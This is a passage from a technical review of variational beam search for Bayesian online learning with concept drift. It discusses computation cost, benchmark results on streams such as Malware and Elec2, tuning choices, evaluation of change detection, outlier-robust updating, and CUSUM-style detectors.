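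Computation and memory both grow in proportion to K. For a network with 100,000 weights and a mean and variance for each, a beam of six stores 1.2 million numbers between batches, and twice as many before pruning. Li and colleagues say that VBS takes about 2K times as much computation as either greedy search or VCL. However, VBS performs 2K updates per batch, while VCL performs one and greedy search performs two, so by this count the factor is 2K for VCL but only K for greedy search.

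Their reported running times mostly agree with this count:

| Method | Image classification | Malware detection on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| VCL | 5 hours | under 10 minutes |
| Greedy search | 5 hours on 2 GPUs | about 2.5 hours |
| VBS, K = 3 | 5 hours on 6 GPUs | about 6 hours |
| VBS, K = 6 | 10 hours on 6 GPUs | about 12 hours |

For the images, greedy search took 10 GPU-hours, keeping K = 3 histories took 30, and keeping K = 6 took 60. Each history's updates are independent of the others, so extra processors can shorten the running time without reducing the total computation.

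The gap between VCL and greedy search is much larger in the malware experiment, at least a factor of 15. Li and colleagues attribute it to their implementation, which inverted a matrix for 482 features to compute the evidence for each new observation. With a standard formula that updates the inverse directly, the work per observation would grow with the square of the number of features instead of the cube.

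The computation per batch doesn't increase with the length of the stream, because VBS needs only the K current posteriors and their weights. Each posterior already accounts for its history's past. The sequences of 0s and 1s are labels, which the user can discard. A user who wants the most probable list of changes afterwards must keep them, which takes K bits per step, or about 81 kilobytes for the 107,856 programs in the malware dataset with K = 6.

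## Does it predict better than standard Bayesian online learning?

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared VBS with other methods on six benchmarks, and their results are still the main evidence on how well it predicts. VBS beat VCL on all six. It also beat Bayesian forgetting on the four streams of real data, though by less than 1% on one. Bayesian forgetting did slightly better on the other two, which were streams of artificially altered images.

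### Four streams with concept drift

The experiments on the four real data streams use Bayesian linear regression, which has exact update formulas. The model receives one observation at a time and predicts each target before seeing it.

- **Malware** contains 107,856 computer programs from November 2010 to July 2014, in monthly order, with 482 features each. The target is the share of 52 antivirus products that flag the program.
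- **SensorDrift** is the gas-sensor dataset with acetaldehyde as the target. It has 2,926 readings of 128 features.
- **Elec2** contains 45,263 half-hourly records from the electricity markets of two Australian states, with 14 features. The original task was to predict whether the price in New South Wales was up or down relative to the previous 24 hours. Li and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no label with a probability.
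- **Basketball** contains players' positions, recorded 25 times a second. The model predicts the next position from the current one. Ten trajectories served for tuning and another ten for testing.

For the first three streams, the score is the average absolute difference between prediction and target. On Malware and Elec2 the model works with log-odds, which Li and colleagues convert back to probabilities before measuring the error. For basketball, the score is the average log-likelihood of the true next position, so higher is better.

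In all four tests, Li and colleagues evaluated the predictions using only the posterior's most probable point. The scores therefore measure how good the estimates are, but not whether the model's uncertainty about its parameters is realistic.

### Two streams of altered images

To test covariate drift, Li and colleagues used two standard collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) and SVHN (house numbers). Each stream had 100 batches. After every three batches, they applied a new random combination of rotation, scaling and shifting to all the images. The standard deviation was 10 degrees for the rotations and 0.3 for the scaling factor.

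The classifier was a small network with four convolutional layers and an output layer. Every method started from a network trained on the full, unaltered dataset. After each batch, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on test images with the same alterations.

### The baselines and the results

VCL, Bayesian forgetting at every step, and BOCD served as baselines. BOCD kept only the three or six most probable run lengths, and for the neural networks it used the evidence lower bound instead of the exact evidence.

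Two further baselines are at opposite extremes. *Laplace propagation* is an older method, related to VCL, that approximates each posterior by a normal distribution around its most probable point. In linear regression this point is the same as VCL's, so the two methods score identically on the real streams. The *independent* model learns each batch from scratch and has a Bayesian and a non-Bayesian version.

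The table gives accuracy in per cent for the images. The other scores are multiplied by 100, so an error of 11.61 on Malware means the predicted share was off by 0.1161 on average.

| Method | Malware (lower is better) | SensorDrift (lower is better) | Elec2 (lower is better) | Basketball (higher is better) | CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | SVHN (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBS, K = 6 | 11.61 | 10.53 | 7.28 | 29.49 ± 3.12 | 69.2 ± 0.9 | 89.6 ± 0.5 |
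| VBS, K = 3 | 11.65 | 10.71 | 7.28 | 29.22 ± 2.63 | 68.9 ± 0.9 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| Greedy search, K = 1 | 11.65 | 10.86 | 7.27 | 29.25 ± 2.59 | 68.2 ± 0.8 | 88.9 ± 0.5 |
| Bayesian forgetting | 11.71 | 11.40 | 13.37 | 24.17 ± 2.29 | 69.8 ± 0.8 | 89.9 ± 0.5 |
| BOCD, K = 6 | 12.93 | 24.34 | 12.49 | 22.96 ± 7.42 | 65.6 ± 0.8 | 88.2 ± 0.5 |
| BOCD, K = 3 | 12.74 | 24.31 | 12.49 | 20.93 ± 7.83 | 67.3 ± 0.8 | 88.8 ± 0.5 |
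| VCL | 13.27 | 24.90 | 16.59 | 3.48 ± 25.53 | 66.7 ± 0.8 | 88.7 ± 0.5 |
| Laplace propagation | 13.27 | 24.90 | 16.59 | 3.48 ± 25.53 | 62.6 ± 1.0 | 82.8 ± 0.9 |
| Independent, Bayesian | 16.6 | 27.71 | 12.48 | −44.87 ± 16.88 | 64.5 ± 0.3 | 87.8 ± 0.1 |
| Independent, non-Bayesian | 16.6 | 27.71 | 12.48 | −44.87 ± 16.88 | 63.7 ± 0.5 | 85.5 ± 0.7 |

Compared with VCL, VBS with K = 6 lowers the error by 13% on Malware and by more than half on SensorDrift and Elec2. This is good evidence that some forgetting helps on these streams. The benchmark scores only the latest data, so VCL's higher error isn't a failure at the task it was designed for.

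Bayesian forgetting is the more demanding comparison because it also forgets old data, though without testing for shifts. VBS's error is lower than Bayesian forgetting's by 0.9% on Malware, 8% on SensorDrift and 46% on Elec2. On basketball, VBS's average log-likelihood is 0.053 higher, which means it assigned the true next position a probability density about 5% higher at a typical step.

VBS came first on both image streams in the workshop paper by Li and colleagues, which had no Bayesian forgetting baseline. The conference paper included that baseline, and Bayesian forgetting came first on both streams.

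### Evenly spaced shifts favour a fixed rate

Li and colleagues suspect that Bayesian forgetting did well on the images because the shifts were fairly regular, and the settings support this explanation. Bayesian forgetting used β = 0.9 at every batch, so old data keep 0.9³, or 73%, of their weight over three batches. VBS used β = 2/3, so tempering once at each shift would leave them 67%. Bayesian forgetting therefore reduces the weight of old data about as much as VBS would with perfect detection, and it can't miss a shift because it tempers at every batch.

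Bayesian forgetting would fit less well if the same number of shifts came in bursts, with long calm periods between them. With β = 0.9, it never retains more than ten batches' worth of data. A model that tempers only at shifts could retain all the data from 30 calm batches, then forget several times in quick succession when the shifts resumed. VBS was meant for irregular shifts like these, but the image benchmark doesn't include them.

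The design favours VBS in another respect. The model behind the change variable requires that no batch mix old and new conditions, and here every shift falls exactly between two batches.

### Does covariate drift call for forgetting?

The image results raise a more basic question, which is why forgetting should help at all when only the inputs change. For input–target pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), Bayes' rule gives

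p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) × p(xᵢ).

If the input distribution doesn't depend on θ, the factors p(xᵢ) cancel when the posterior is normalized, so changing them doesn't affect how the model should learn from each labelled example. If the model can represent the true p(y|x), old examples stay valid, and discarding them only wastes information.

The conclusion changes when the model is too simple. Suppose a model fits a line through the origin, y = θx, with noise variance 1. It receives 25 observations at x = 1, then five at x = 2. The table gives the expected squared error in estimating the slope that fits best at x = 2.

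| Treatment of the 25 old observations | True relation is a line through the origin | True relation is y = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 0.022 | 0.331 |
| Temper with β = 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Discard them | 0.050 | 0.050 |

If the true relationship between x and y is linear, keeping all the data is best. If it is curved, the best-fitting line has slope 1 at the old inputs and 2 at the new ones, even though p(y|x) never changed. A linear model can't fit both regions, so the old data interfere with fitting the new data.

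Li and colleagues similarly say that a model that remembers too much has trouble adapting because its capacity is finite. Their image network has only about 100,000 weights, and the weights that work best for upright, full-size digits may not be best for tilted, shrunken ones. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, note that deep networks often predict inaccurately when the test distribution shifts, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

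A larger network might gain much less from forgetting, because training on varied images tends to make a classifier more accurate. Engineers often add rotated and rescaled copies of images to the training data for this reason. Forgetting may also help by limiting how far approximation errors build up, since VCL ignores correlations between weights at each of the 100 updates. Li and colleagues did not train a larger network, or a single network on all the images seen so far, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

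The same problem makes it unclear whether the label "concept drift" fits the real streams. A linear model of malware is surely too simple, so a change in which programs are common would shift its best coefficients even if antivirus products judged every program as before. The benchmark shows that old data became misleading for these models, but not that p(y|x) changed.

### How often did the tuned model forget?

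Li and colleagues chose most settings for Malware, SensorDrift and Elec2 by performance on an early part of each stream, such as the first month of Malware and the first 4,000 records of Elec2. For basketball, they used the ten tuning trajectories. For the images, they chose VBS's β by performance on 5,000 images set aside from the original test set.

| Stream | VBS: prior change probability | VBS: β | Bayesian forgetting: β | BOCD: hazard rate |
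|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0.5 | 0.83 to 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.3 |
| SensorDrift | 0.507 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Elec2 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| Basketball | 0.505 to 0.513 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Images | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Where VBS has a range, the setting depended on the beam size K. Larger beams used a larger β, so each tempering was milder. Li and colleagues tried no prior change probability below 0.5 on the real streams, and on Malware and Elec2 they tried only 0.5.

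Read literally, a prior of 0.5 on Malware means about 1,200 changes a month. Nobody believes that, so the setting makes more sense as part of a forgetting rule. At ξ₀ = 0, greedy search tempers whenever the evidence favours a change at all. If V₀ and V₁ are the predictive variances without and with tempering, and e is the prediction error, this happens when

e² > V₀V₁ ln(V₁/V₀) / (V₁ − V₀).

The right-hand side always lies between V₀ and V₁. When β is close to 1, these are nearly equal, so the rule is to temper whenever the error exceeds about one predicted standard deviation. If the predictive distribution is normal and accurate, that happens at nearly a third of steps, even if the stream never changes.

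In the running example, with β = 0.83, the model's memory on a stable stream would settle at around 20 observations. If the errors were twice as large as predicted, the model would temper at about 62% of steps and its memory would shorten. Greedy search with these settings therefore behaves much like exponential forgetting, with a rate that adapts to the size of recent errors. This can be very useful, but it is quite different from finding rare change points.

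The noise variance determines what counts as a large error, and its tuned values vary widely. On Malware it was 40, equivalent to a standard deviation of 6.3, while the targets range only from −5 to 4 in log-odds. Greedy search therefore tempers only after an extreme miss, such as rating a program as almost certainly harmless when nearly every antivirus product flags it. Forgetting must be much rarer on Malware than on Elec2. This is consistent with the tuned β of 0.999 for Bayesian forgetting, which gives a memory of about 1,000 programs.

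On Elec2, the assumed noise variance was 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds. Probability changes by at most a quarter as much as log-odds do, so an average error of 0.073 in probability corresponds to at least 0.29 in log-odds, well above the assumed noise. If the model stopped tempering for long, its posterior would narrow, more errors would exceed the predicted standard deviation, and tempering would resume, so the model probably forgets very often.

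For SensorDrift, Li and colleagues set the noise variance to 1 after scaling the data, while the average error was only about 0.11. If both figures are on the same scale, most errors are too small to affect the test. The decision to forget then depends mainly on the prior log-odds of 0.028. With those odds, the model forgets whenever forgetting would raise the predictive variance by less than about 6%. It therefore forgets when its uncertainty about the kind of input it has just received is already low, whether or not its prediction was wrong.

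VBS used Bayesian forgetting instead of tempering on this stream, so the comparison is between forgetting at every step and forgetting only at selected steps, with β tuned separately for each. Selecting the steps with greedy search lowered the prediction error from 11.40 to 10.86, but this doesn't show that the sensors changed at those steps.

On Elec2, by contrast, the two methods differ in two ways. VBS tempers selectively and keeps its estimate, while Bayesian forgetting acts at every step and pulls the estimate towards the original prior. Li and colleagues did not include tempering at every step as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 46% reduction comes from the change test and how much from keeping the estimate.

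### BOCD at two extremes

BOCD did poorly on the real streams, perhaps because its tuned hazard rates were so high. A rate of 0.9 implies segments of 1.1 observations on average, and 0.99 was the highest value Li and colleagues tried. Both are far above the 1/250 and 1/1,000 that Adams and MacKay used.

On Elec2, BOCD scored 12.49 and the independent model 12.48. With a hazard rate of 0.9, BOCD seems to have restarted so often that it became almost the same method.

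On SensorDrift it ended up near VCL instead, at 24.34 against 24.90, despite a hazard rate of 0.6. If the original prior is a standard normal distribution, as in Li and colleagues' straight-line example, a fresh start with 128 scaled features has a predictive variance of about 129, compared with little more than 1 for a well-trained model. The fresh start's density near an accurate prediction is then about 11 times lower, while a hazard rate of 0.6 raises the odds of a restart only to 1.5 to 1. The long run therefore remains more probable, even if its predictions have become mediocre.

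Both outcomes support a partial reset, because choosing between keeping everything and keeping nothing worked badly on these streams. But the BOCD figures probably understate how well the method can perform. Li and colleagues predicted from only the most probable run length, while BOCD normally averages over all of them. They also tried no hazard rate below 0.1 on the real streams. On CIFAR-10, keeping six run lengths gave lower accuracy than keeping three (65.6% against 67.3%), which is hard to explain if extra run lengths only improve the approximation.

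Li and colleagues also report a mistake in the BOCD baseline, in the notes published with their code. The program added new run lengths and predicted new observations in the wrong order. They corrected it and say this affects all the experiments, but that the results "do not change much".

### Elec2 and the last observed label

VBS has its largest advantage over Bayesian forgetting on Elec2, which is also the most criticised of the datasets. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) showed that repeating the last label is correct 85% of the time in the original yes-or-no task. This rule would be correct only 51% of the time if the labels were independent, but the price stays up or down for long stretches.

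Žliobaitė then tested a deliberately useless change detector that ignored the inputs, predicted the most common label since its last restart, and restarted at random. Its accuracy was 58% with no restarts and rose as restarts became more frequent, reaching 85% with a restart at every step. High accuracy on Elec2 therefore doesn't show that a method detects drift well. Žliobaitė also ran twelve standard classifiers, and only two beat repeating the previous label.

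This criticism applies to Li and colleagues' version in a modified form, because their target is a probability. The matching baseline is to repeat the last target, which they don't report. Their independent model comes close to it, however. After one observation with input x and target y, and with a standard normal prior and noise variance σ², its prediction for the next input x′ is

y × (x′ᵀx) / (σ² + xᵀx).

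With σ² = 0.01 and inputs that change little in half an hour, the independent model's prediction is almost equal to the last target, y. Its error of 12.48 is therefore probably close to that of simply repeating the last target. VBS's error is 42% lower, so it does learn something more than that. VCL and Bayesian forgetting both do worse than the independent model.

The result for Bayesian forgetting looks at least partly like a tuning problem. Li and colleagues tried values of β as low as 0.001, which erases nearly everything at each step and makes the method almost identical to the independent model. One of the settings they tried would therefore have scored about 12.5, but they chose 0.98 by tuning on the first 4,000 records, which cover less than three months. Faster forgetting would evidently have worked better on the remaining two years or more.

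Fast forgetting may help because of how the target is defined. *AIBL* (2026), a study of a learner that stores past cases, lists the price among the dataset's eight variables. If Li and colleagues kept it as an input, their model has to predict whether the current price is high relative to the past day. The same price is high after a cheap day and low after an expensive one, so the correct relation between input and target keeps changing even if the market works as it always has. A linear model without the previous day's prices can follow these changes only by relearning.

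### What the deviations measure

Keeping more change histories made little difference on the four real streams. On each of them, greedy search alone achieved at least 97% of the improvement over VCL that VBS achieved with K = 6, and on Elec2 it did marginally better than the larger beams. Keeping more histories helped more on the image datasets, where greedy search achieved 60% of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and only about a fifth on SVHN.

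Li and colleagues report deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 for VBS on the image data. To remove differences in difficulty between alterations, they divided the 100 accuracies into groups of three batches with the same alteration, computed the standard deviation within each group, and averaged the results. These deviations are not confidence bounds for the average accuracies, although Li and colleagues conclude that VBS and Bayesian forgetting are comparable within confidence bounds.

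The remaining variation is across three consecutive batches, and it includes any steady improvement as the model adapts. For example, accuracies of 68.3%, 69.2% and 70.1% after a shift would have a standard deviation of 0.9 even with no randomness. The Bayesian independent model, which can't improve from batch to batch, has standard deviations of only 0.3 and 0.1. This suggests that much of the variation in the larger standard deviations comes from adaptation rather than noise.

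The calculation also leaves out how much the averages would change with a different sequence of alterations or different random starting points. Bayesian forgetting's lead of 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN could be real or due to chance. Repeating the experiment several times, with the same sequences for both methods, would help show which.

Li and colleagues give no standard deviations for Malware, SensorDrift and Elec2 because the exact formulas involve no random optimisation. But each result comes from a single stream, so a gap as small as 11.61 against 11.71 on Malware might easily reverse on another collection of programs.

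### Later use of the datasets

Researchers still use Elec2 widely, and the repeated label is still hard to beat. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) measured it at 84.8%, compared with 76.3% for naive Bayes, a simple classifier. Adding either of two popular drift detectors raised naive Bayes to about 82%, which is still worse than using no model. They also warn that better predictions don't prove that a detector has found real drift, because more alarms tend to improve the score, up to a point, by triggering retraining on recent data.

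Some recent papers don't compare their methods with simply repeating the last label. *AIBL* reports 87.7% for its own method and 86.0% for online logistic regression, but omits this baseline. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate that settles around 0.146 and suggests that the lack of abrupt jumps may be due to the model's adaptive learning. Repeating the last label gives an error rate of about 0.147.

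Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, correct for this with a measure called temporal kappa. If p is a method's accuracy and p₀ is the accuracy of repeating the last label, it is

(p − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

A method that is only as accurate as repeating the previous label has a temporal kappa of 0, and a perfect one has a temporal kappa of 1. With p₀ = 0.85, an accuracy of 87.7% gives only 0.18. Verma and colleagues found that some streaming learners score below 0 on Elec2. Large pretrained models that predict from a window of recent examples scored well above 0, with roughly twice the temporal kappa of the best conventional ensemble. Elec2 therefore contains structure beyond repeated labels, which is consistent with VBS's low error.

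Another response is to add drift at a known time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) inserts a drift into seven real datasets, including Elec2 and a gas-sensor stream, at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. It repeats this 50 times for each dataset and type of drift, and compares 14 detectors. VBS is not among them, but the design would suit it well because it provides the repeated trials and irregular timing that the 2021 benchmark lacks.

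No independent group appears to have rerun the full 2021 comparison. Its figures come from one implementation by the inventors of VBS, who also chose and tuned the baselines.

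## Are the detected changes real, or outliers and noise?

A method can predict well without finding real changes. For example, greedy search with an even prior tempers often even when the stream never changes. This can be a good way to forget old data, but a user couldn't rely on the detections to tell when the stream had changed.

### Delay and false alarms

A detector has to react quickly to a real change and raise no alarm otherwise. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026) defines the usual measures. Let T be the time of the first alarm and k the last observation before the change.

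- The *average run length* to a false alarm is the expected value of T on a stream that never changes.
- The *detection delay* is the expected value of T − k, counting only the cases with no alarm before the change.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the probability of an alarm without a change, either at each step or over a stream of a given length.

If a detector's average run length is 1,000 observations and a false alarm is equally likely at every step, 63% of unchanged streams will have had a false alarm by observation 1,000.

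The running example shows how the measures trade off. The model has processed 25 observations that average 0, the noise variance is 1 and β is 0.25. It tests one observation at a time and infers a change when the change probability exceeds one half. The values in the table are calculated as if the posterior kept the weight of 25 observations.

| Prior change probability | False detections per observation | Average run length | Chance of detecting a shift of 3 at its first observation |
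|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.003 | 350 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.00003 | 34,000 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | less than one in a billion | over 20 billion | 0.0001 |

Li and colleagues measured none of these quantities. They scored every method on its predictions and showed the detected changes only in plots, for one basketball trajectory and a few words.

### Plays and transitions

The basketball plot compares VBS with BOCD on one trajectory of the player Wesley Matthews. BOCD detected a few abrupt changes, which Li and colleagues interpret as the starts of new plays. VBS detected the gradual transitions between plays. Li and colleagues argue that BOCD detects changes too late to reveal what a player intends, while VBS gives an early warning.

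Whether an alarm is early or false depends on what counts as the change. If the change is the start of the new play, a mark during the transition before it is a false alarm, but if the change is the transition itself, BOCD is late. The plot has no labels to show which of these is the true change.

BOCD's marks also depend on the run-length threshold, which was set by hand and amounts to two seconds of play. VBS ran with the prior of 0.507, which can trigger detections without evidence, so its marks during the transitions are unsurprising.

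### Words that changed their meaning

The study of word meanings is better evidence, because the detected changes can be checked against rough historical dates. A *word embedding* represents each word as a point in space and places words from similar contexts close together. Li and colleagues started from dynamic word embeddings, an earlier model in which every point drifts a little each year. They gave each word its own change variable, so its point stays fixed until the evidence justifies a jump.

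The experiments used three text collections: Google Books from 1900 to 2000, the records of the US Congress from 1875 to 2011, and United Nations debates from 1970 to 2018. In the Congress records, "atom" moved from near "element" to near "nuclear" in 1945, the year of the two atomic bombs. In Google Books, "simulation" moved from near "deception" to near "programming" in the 1950s, as computers arrived. In the United Nations debates, "race" lost its link with "arms" after the Cold War ended in 1991. The drifting model shows the same movements, but its curves are so noisy that a reader has to guess the dates.

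Li and colleagues tuned how large the jumps were and how often they happened, but not when each word jumped, so the agreement with known events is some evidence that the jumps are real. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they chose a few examples from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and don't say how many other words jumped for no apparent reason. Dates such as "1945" also can't be more precise than two years, because the Congress data come in two-year periods.

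The study isn't fully online either, because the model compares each word with fixed context vectors that Li and colleagues trained in advance on the whole collection, including later decades. They fixed the vectors to keep the computation manageable. If the context vectors could change too, a jump in one word would alter the evidence for every other word, and the number of histories would grow very quickly.

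### Dating documents with fewer updates

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a model that rarely updates its word embeddings still retains useful information about each year. They assigned each document the model had not seen to the year whose embeddings gave it the highest likelihood, and measured the average error in years. When they made the prior log-odds more negative, the model updated fewer of its 10,000 words each year and the dating error rose.

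VBS had lower error than "binning", which stores one set of embeddings for every block of L years, when both used the same amount of storage. The error for binning was calculated without training a model, by assuming that the method always finds the right block and then picks a year within it at random.

However, the formula for binning appears to be wrong. Li and colleagues give its average error as (L − 1)/2 years. For two years drawn independently from the same block, the average distance is

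(L² − 1)/(3L),

which is 3.3 years for a ten-year block instead of 4.5. The published comparison therefore makes binning look worse than it is, and the real advantage of VBS is smaller. On the other hand, no actual model would find the right block every time.

Even if VBS clearly won, that would show only that its jumps preserve information about dates. Comparing it with a model that makes the same number of jumps at random times would test whether their timing matters.

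Labels are difficult but not impossible to obtain. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues, 2021) uses satellite measurements of 114 locations in Myanmar. Analysts dated the forest clearances by inspecting high-resolution images, so the researchers could check each alarm against a date. Without such labels, one can say that a detected change improved the predictions or has a plausible explanation, but not how many detections were false or how many changes the method missed.

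### One extreme value

Cloudy images are also a common source of false alarms in the satellite data, because software removes most of them but misses some. In one series from Myanmar, a stray reading from November 2017 stands out as clearly as the clearance that began in October 2019. The readings returned to normal after the stray one, but not after the clearance began.

A test based on normal distributions gives such readings too much weight because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the distance from the mean. Suppose the next observation in the running example is 10. Tempering widens the predictive distribution only slightly, but this far from the mean, the log evidence ratio is still 4.9. With a prior change probability of 0.1, the posterior change probability is 0.94. BOCD's log evidence ratio is much larger, about 42, because its alternative is the original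 prior, which has a predictive variance of 10.

Suppose the 10 was a faulty reading and the next ten observations are all 0. The damage depends on how the model responded:

| Response to the outlier | Estimate right after it | Estimate ten observations later | Weight behind the later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change inferred | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 observations |
| Tempering, β = 0.25 | 1.38 | 0.58 | 17 observations |
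| Restart from the original prior | 9.0 | 0 | 10 observations |

The restart makes the estimate much worse at first, but BOCD corrects it at the next observation. A segment that begins with a 10 predicts a 0 very badly, so BOCD restarts again and leaves the outlier in its own segment. However, BOCD loses all 25 earlier observations. Tempering keeps a quarter of their weight, but it also keeps the outlier, which has more influence now that the earlier observations count for less. Restarting is arguably less harmful than tempering when estimating a single mean, but it does far more harm to a neural network.

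Keeping several histories helps here. A greedy model discards the history without a change, but if VBS keeps it and weights both histories by the full Bayesian rule, that history has the higher weight again at the sixth observation of 0.

### A separate explanation for outliers

In BOCD, an observation either continues the current segment or starts a new one. Wendelberger and colleagues add a third possibility, that it comes from a fixed outlier distribution unrelated to either segment.

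For example, suppose the three possibilities have prior probabilities of 0.89, 0.1 and 0.01, and outliers have mean 0 and variance 100. When the 10 arrives, the probability that it is an outlier is 0.74, and the probability that it starts a new segment is 0.26. If the next observation is 0, the outlier probability rises to 0.99, and if it is 10 again, the new-segment probability rises above 0.99. One extra observation is therefore enough to distinguish the two, and if the 10 was an outlier, the model can then remove it from its sums.

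This works well when outliers are isolated and the user can describe them in advance. To limit computation, the method tracks only the most recent outlier and considers only recent suspicious points.

### Limiting the influence of one observation

Other methods modify Bayes' rule so that no single observation can move the model far. This approach is called *generalised Bayesian inference*.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018) did this for BOCD in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*. The β in the title is unrelated to tempering, so call it b here. Ordinary updating scores an observation by the logarithm of its density f, which has no lower limit. The β-divergence scores it mainly by

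fᵇ/b,

which can't fall below zero. A second term depends on the model's spread but not on the observation. As b approaches 0, the score becomes equivalent to the ordinary logarithm.

With b = 0.1, the advantage of a new segment when the 10 arrives falls from 42 to about 5. For an observation of 100, the advantage falls below 0.1 because both explanations score close to zero. The method therefore ignores very extreme values, but a moderately extreme one can still cause a false alarm, especially at a high hazard rate. Knoblauch and colleagues call the method doubly robust because they apply the divergence to both the parameters and the run lengths. The posterior then no longer has a closed form, and approximating it takes more computation.

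Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) removed that obstacle in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. Their method compares slopes instead of densities. A model's *score* is the slope of its log density with respect to the observation x. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, the score is μ − x. The method fits the model's score to that of the data and weights each observation by m(x)², which shrinks for extreme values. The resulting loss is quadratic in μ, so a normal prior leads to a normal posterior. With suitable scaling, an observation adds m(x)² to the precision instead of 1. If m is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary updating. They report that their method runs more than ten times faster than its closest competitor.

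A third approach keeps the ordinary likelihood but raises it to a power that depends on how surprising the observation is. *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) introduced it as the weighted observation likelihood filter, or WoLF. A common choice for the power is

W² = 1/(1 + r²/c²),

where r is the distance between the observation and its prediction, in units of the noise, and c sets where the weighting begins to matter. The observation then adds W² to the precision. With c = 3, one new observation moves the estimate in the running example as follows:

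| New observation | Ordinary move | Weight W² | Weighted move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.90 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 3.85 | 0.0009 | 0.004 |

The ordinary move grows in proportion to the observation. The weighted one peaks near 3 and then shrinks towards zero.

The *posterior influence function* measures an outlier's effect as the KL divergence between the posterior after a normal observation and the posterior after an outlier in its place. If the normal observation is 0, ordinary updating gives a divergence of 1.9 for an outlier of 10 and 192 for one of 100, and the divergence grows without limit as the outlier gets larger. The weighted update gives 0.014 and 0.0005. Researchers call a posterior robust if the divergence has an upper limit that holds for every outlier.

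### The price after a real change

After a real shift, every new observation looks like an outlier. Suppose the mean moves to 10. Ordinary updating gets halfway to the new mean after 25 observations, while the weighted update needs about 165. For a shift of 1, the weighted update needs only 27 observations instead of 25. Weighting alone therefore worsens catastrophic remembering most for large shifts, which would be the easiest to detect.

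So a robust model still needs some way to infer a change, and outliers can distort that inference. Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* for a model that sorts observations into *regimes*, each with its own parameters. The model can create a new regime at any time, or return to an old one without relearning it. Weighted updates protect the parameters of each regime, but a single outlier can still cause the model to create a new one, because the more extreme an observation is, the better a new regime with a broad prior explains it compared with the existing ones.

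Their remedy is to decide on the regime only once per batch of B observations and to multiply each observation's log density by its weight W². For example, a batch might contain one 10 and three 0s. If all four are scored, for simplicity, with the predictions made before the batch, the 10 raises the log odds of a new regime by 42, or by 3.5 after weighting. Each 0 lowers the log odds by 1.1. With a prior of 0.1, the probability of a new regime is then 0.11. For the 10 alone it would be 0.78 even with the weight, so batching and weighting are both necessary.

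The drawback is a delay, because the model can't switch in the middle of a batch. If the change comes at the last observation in a batch, it looks like an outlier, and the model can't switch until after another full batch.

Yiu and colleagues measured this on simulated data with three regimes. The target depended on 100 features, and 1% of the values were outliers between −600 and 600.

| Method | Share of detections that were real | Share of real changes detected | Delay |
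|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and batches | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| Weights only | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.0 |
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

The models in the last two rows had short delays on the real changes they detected because they switched constantly. This switching also created more than 30 false regimes, so delay means little without the number of false alarms.

Batching helps on some datasets but not others. On Microsoft share orders, tuning selected B = 1, which turns batching off, because the regimes can change quickly. On hourly electricity demand, the batched model had the lowest prediction error of the online methods and found new regimes from March 2020, when the pandemic began. The other two versions mostly stayed in one regime.

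Yiu and colleagues also ran the method of Altamirano and colleagues on the drilling data that Adams and MacKay used, without first removing the outliers. It was the most stable method tested, but it missed a change near observation 1,500 and needed time to recalibrate after changes. Giving the regime model a heavy-tailed distribution, a common remedy for outliers, did not prevent false regimes.

VBS has none of these protections. Its batches in the image experiments were large enough that a few bad images would have little effect, but on the four real streams it tested single observations under a normal likelihood. Weighting the likelihood inside its evidence ratio would be a natural extension, but VBS would also need to wait before each decision.

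### Setting the false-alarm rate in advance

Statisticians who monitor factories or sensors usually begin with the false-alarm rate and then look for the fastest detector that respects it. The classic method is *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which Page introduced in 1954. To detect a move of the mean from 0 to 1 with noise variance 1, it computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold. The term xₜ − 0.5 is the log-likelihood ratio of the two means. It averages −0.5 before the change, which keeps the sum near zero, and +0.5 after it. With a threshold of 5, a standard approximation gives an average run length of about 940 observations and a delay of about 10. Greedy search with a prior of 0.1 never detects the same shift from single observations.

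This version of CUSUM needs to know both means. Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *focus and focus-cpt*, provide software for the case where neither is known. At every step the algorithm, called FOCuS, finds the change time and the two means that best explain the data, and compares their likelihood with that of a single mean. For normal data with variance 1, n₀ observations before the split and n₁ after it, and averages that differ by d, the statistic is

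d² × n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁).

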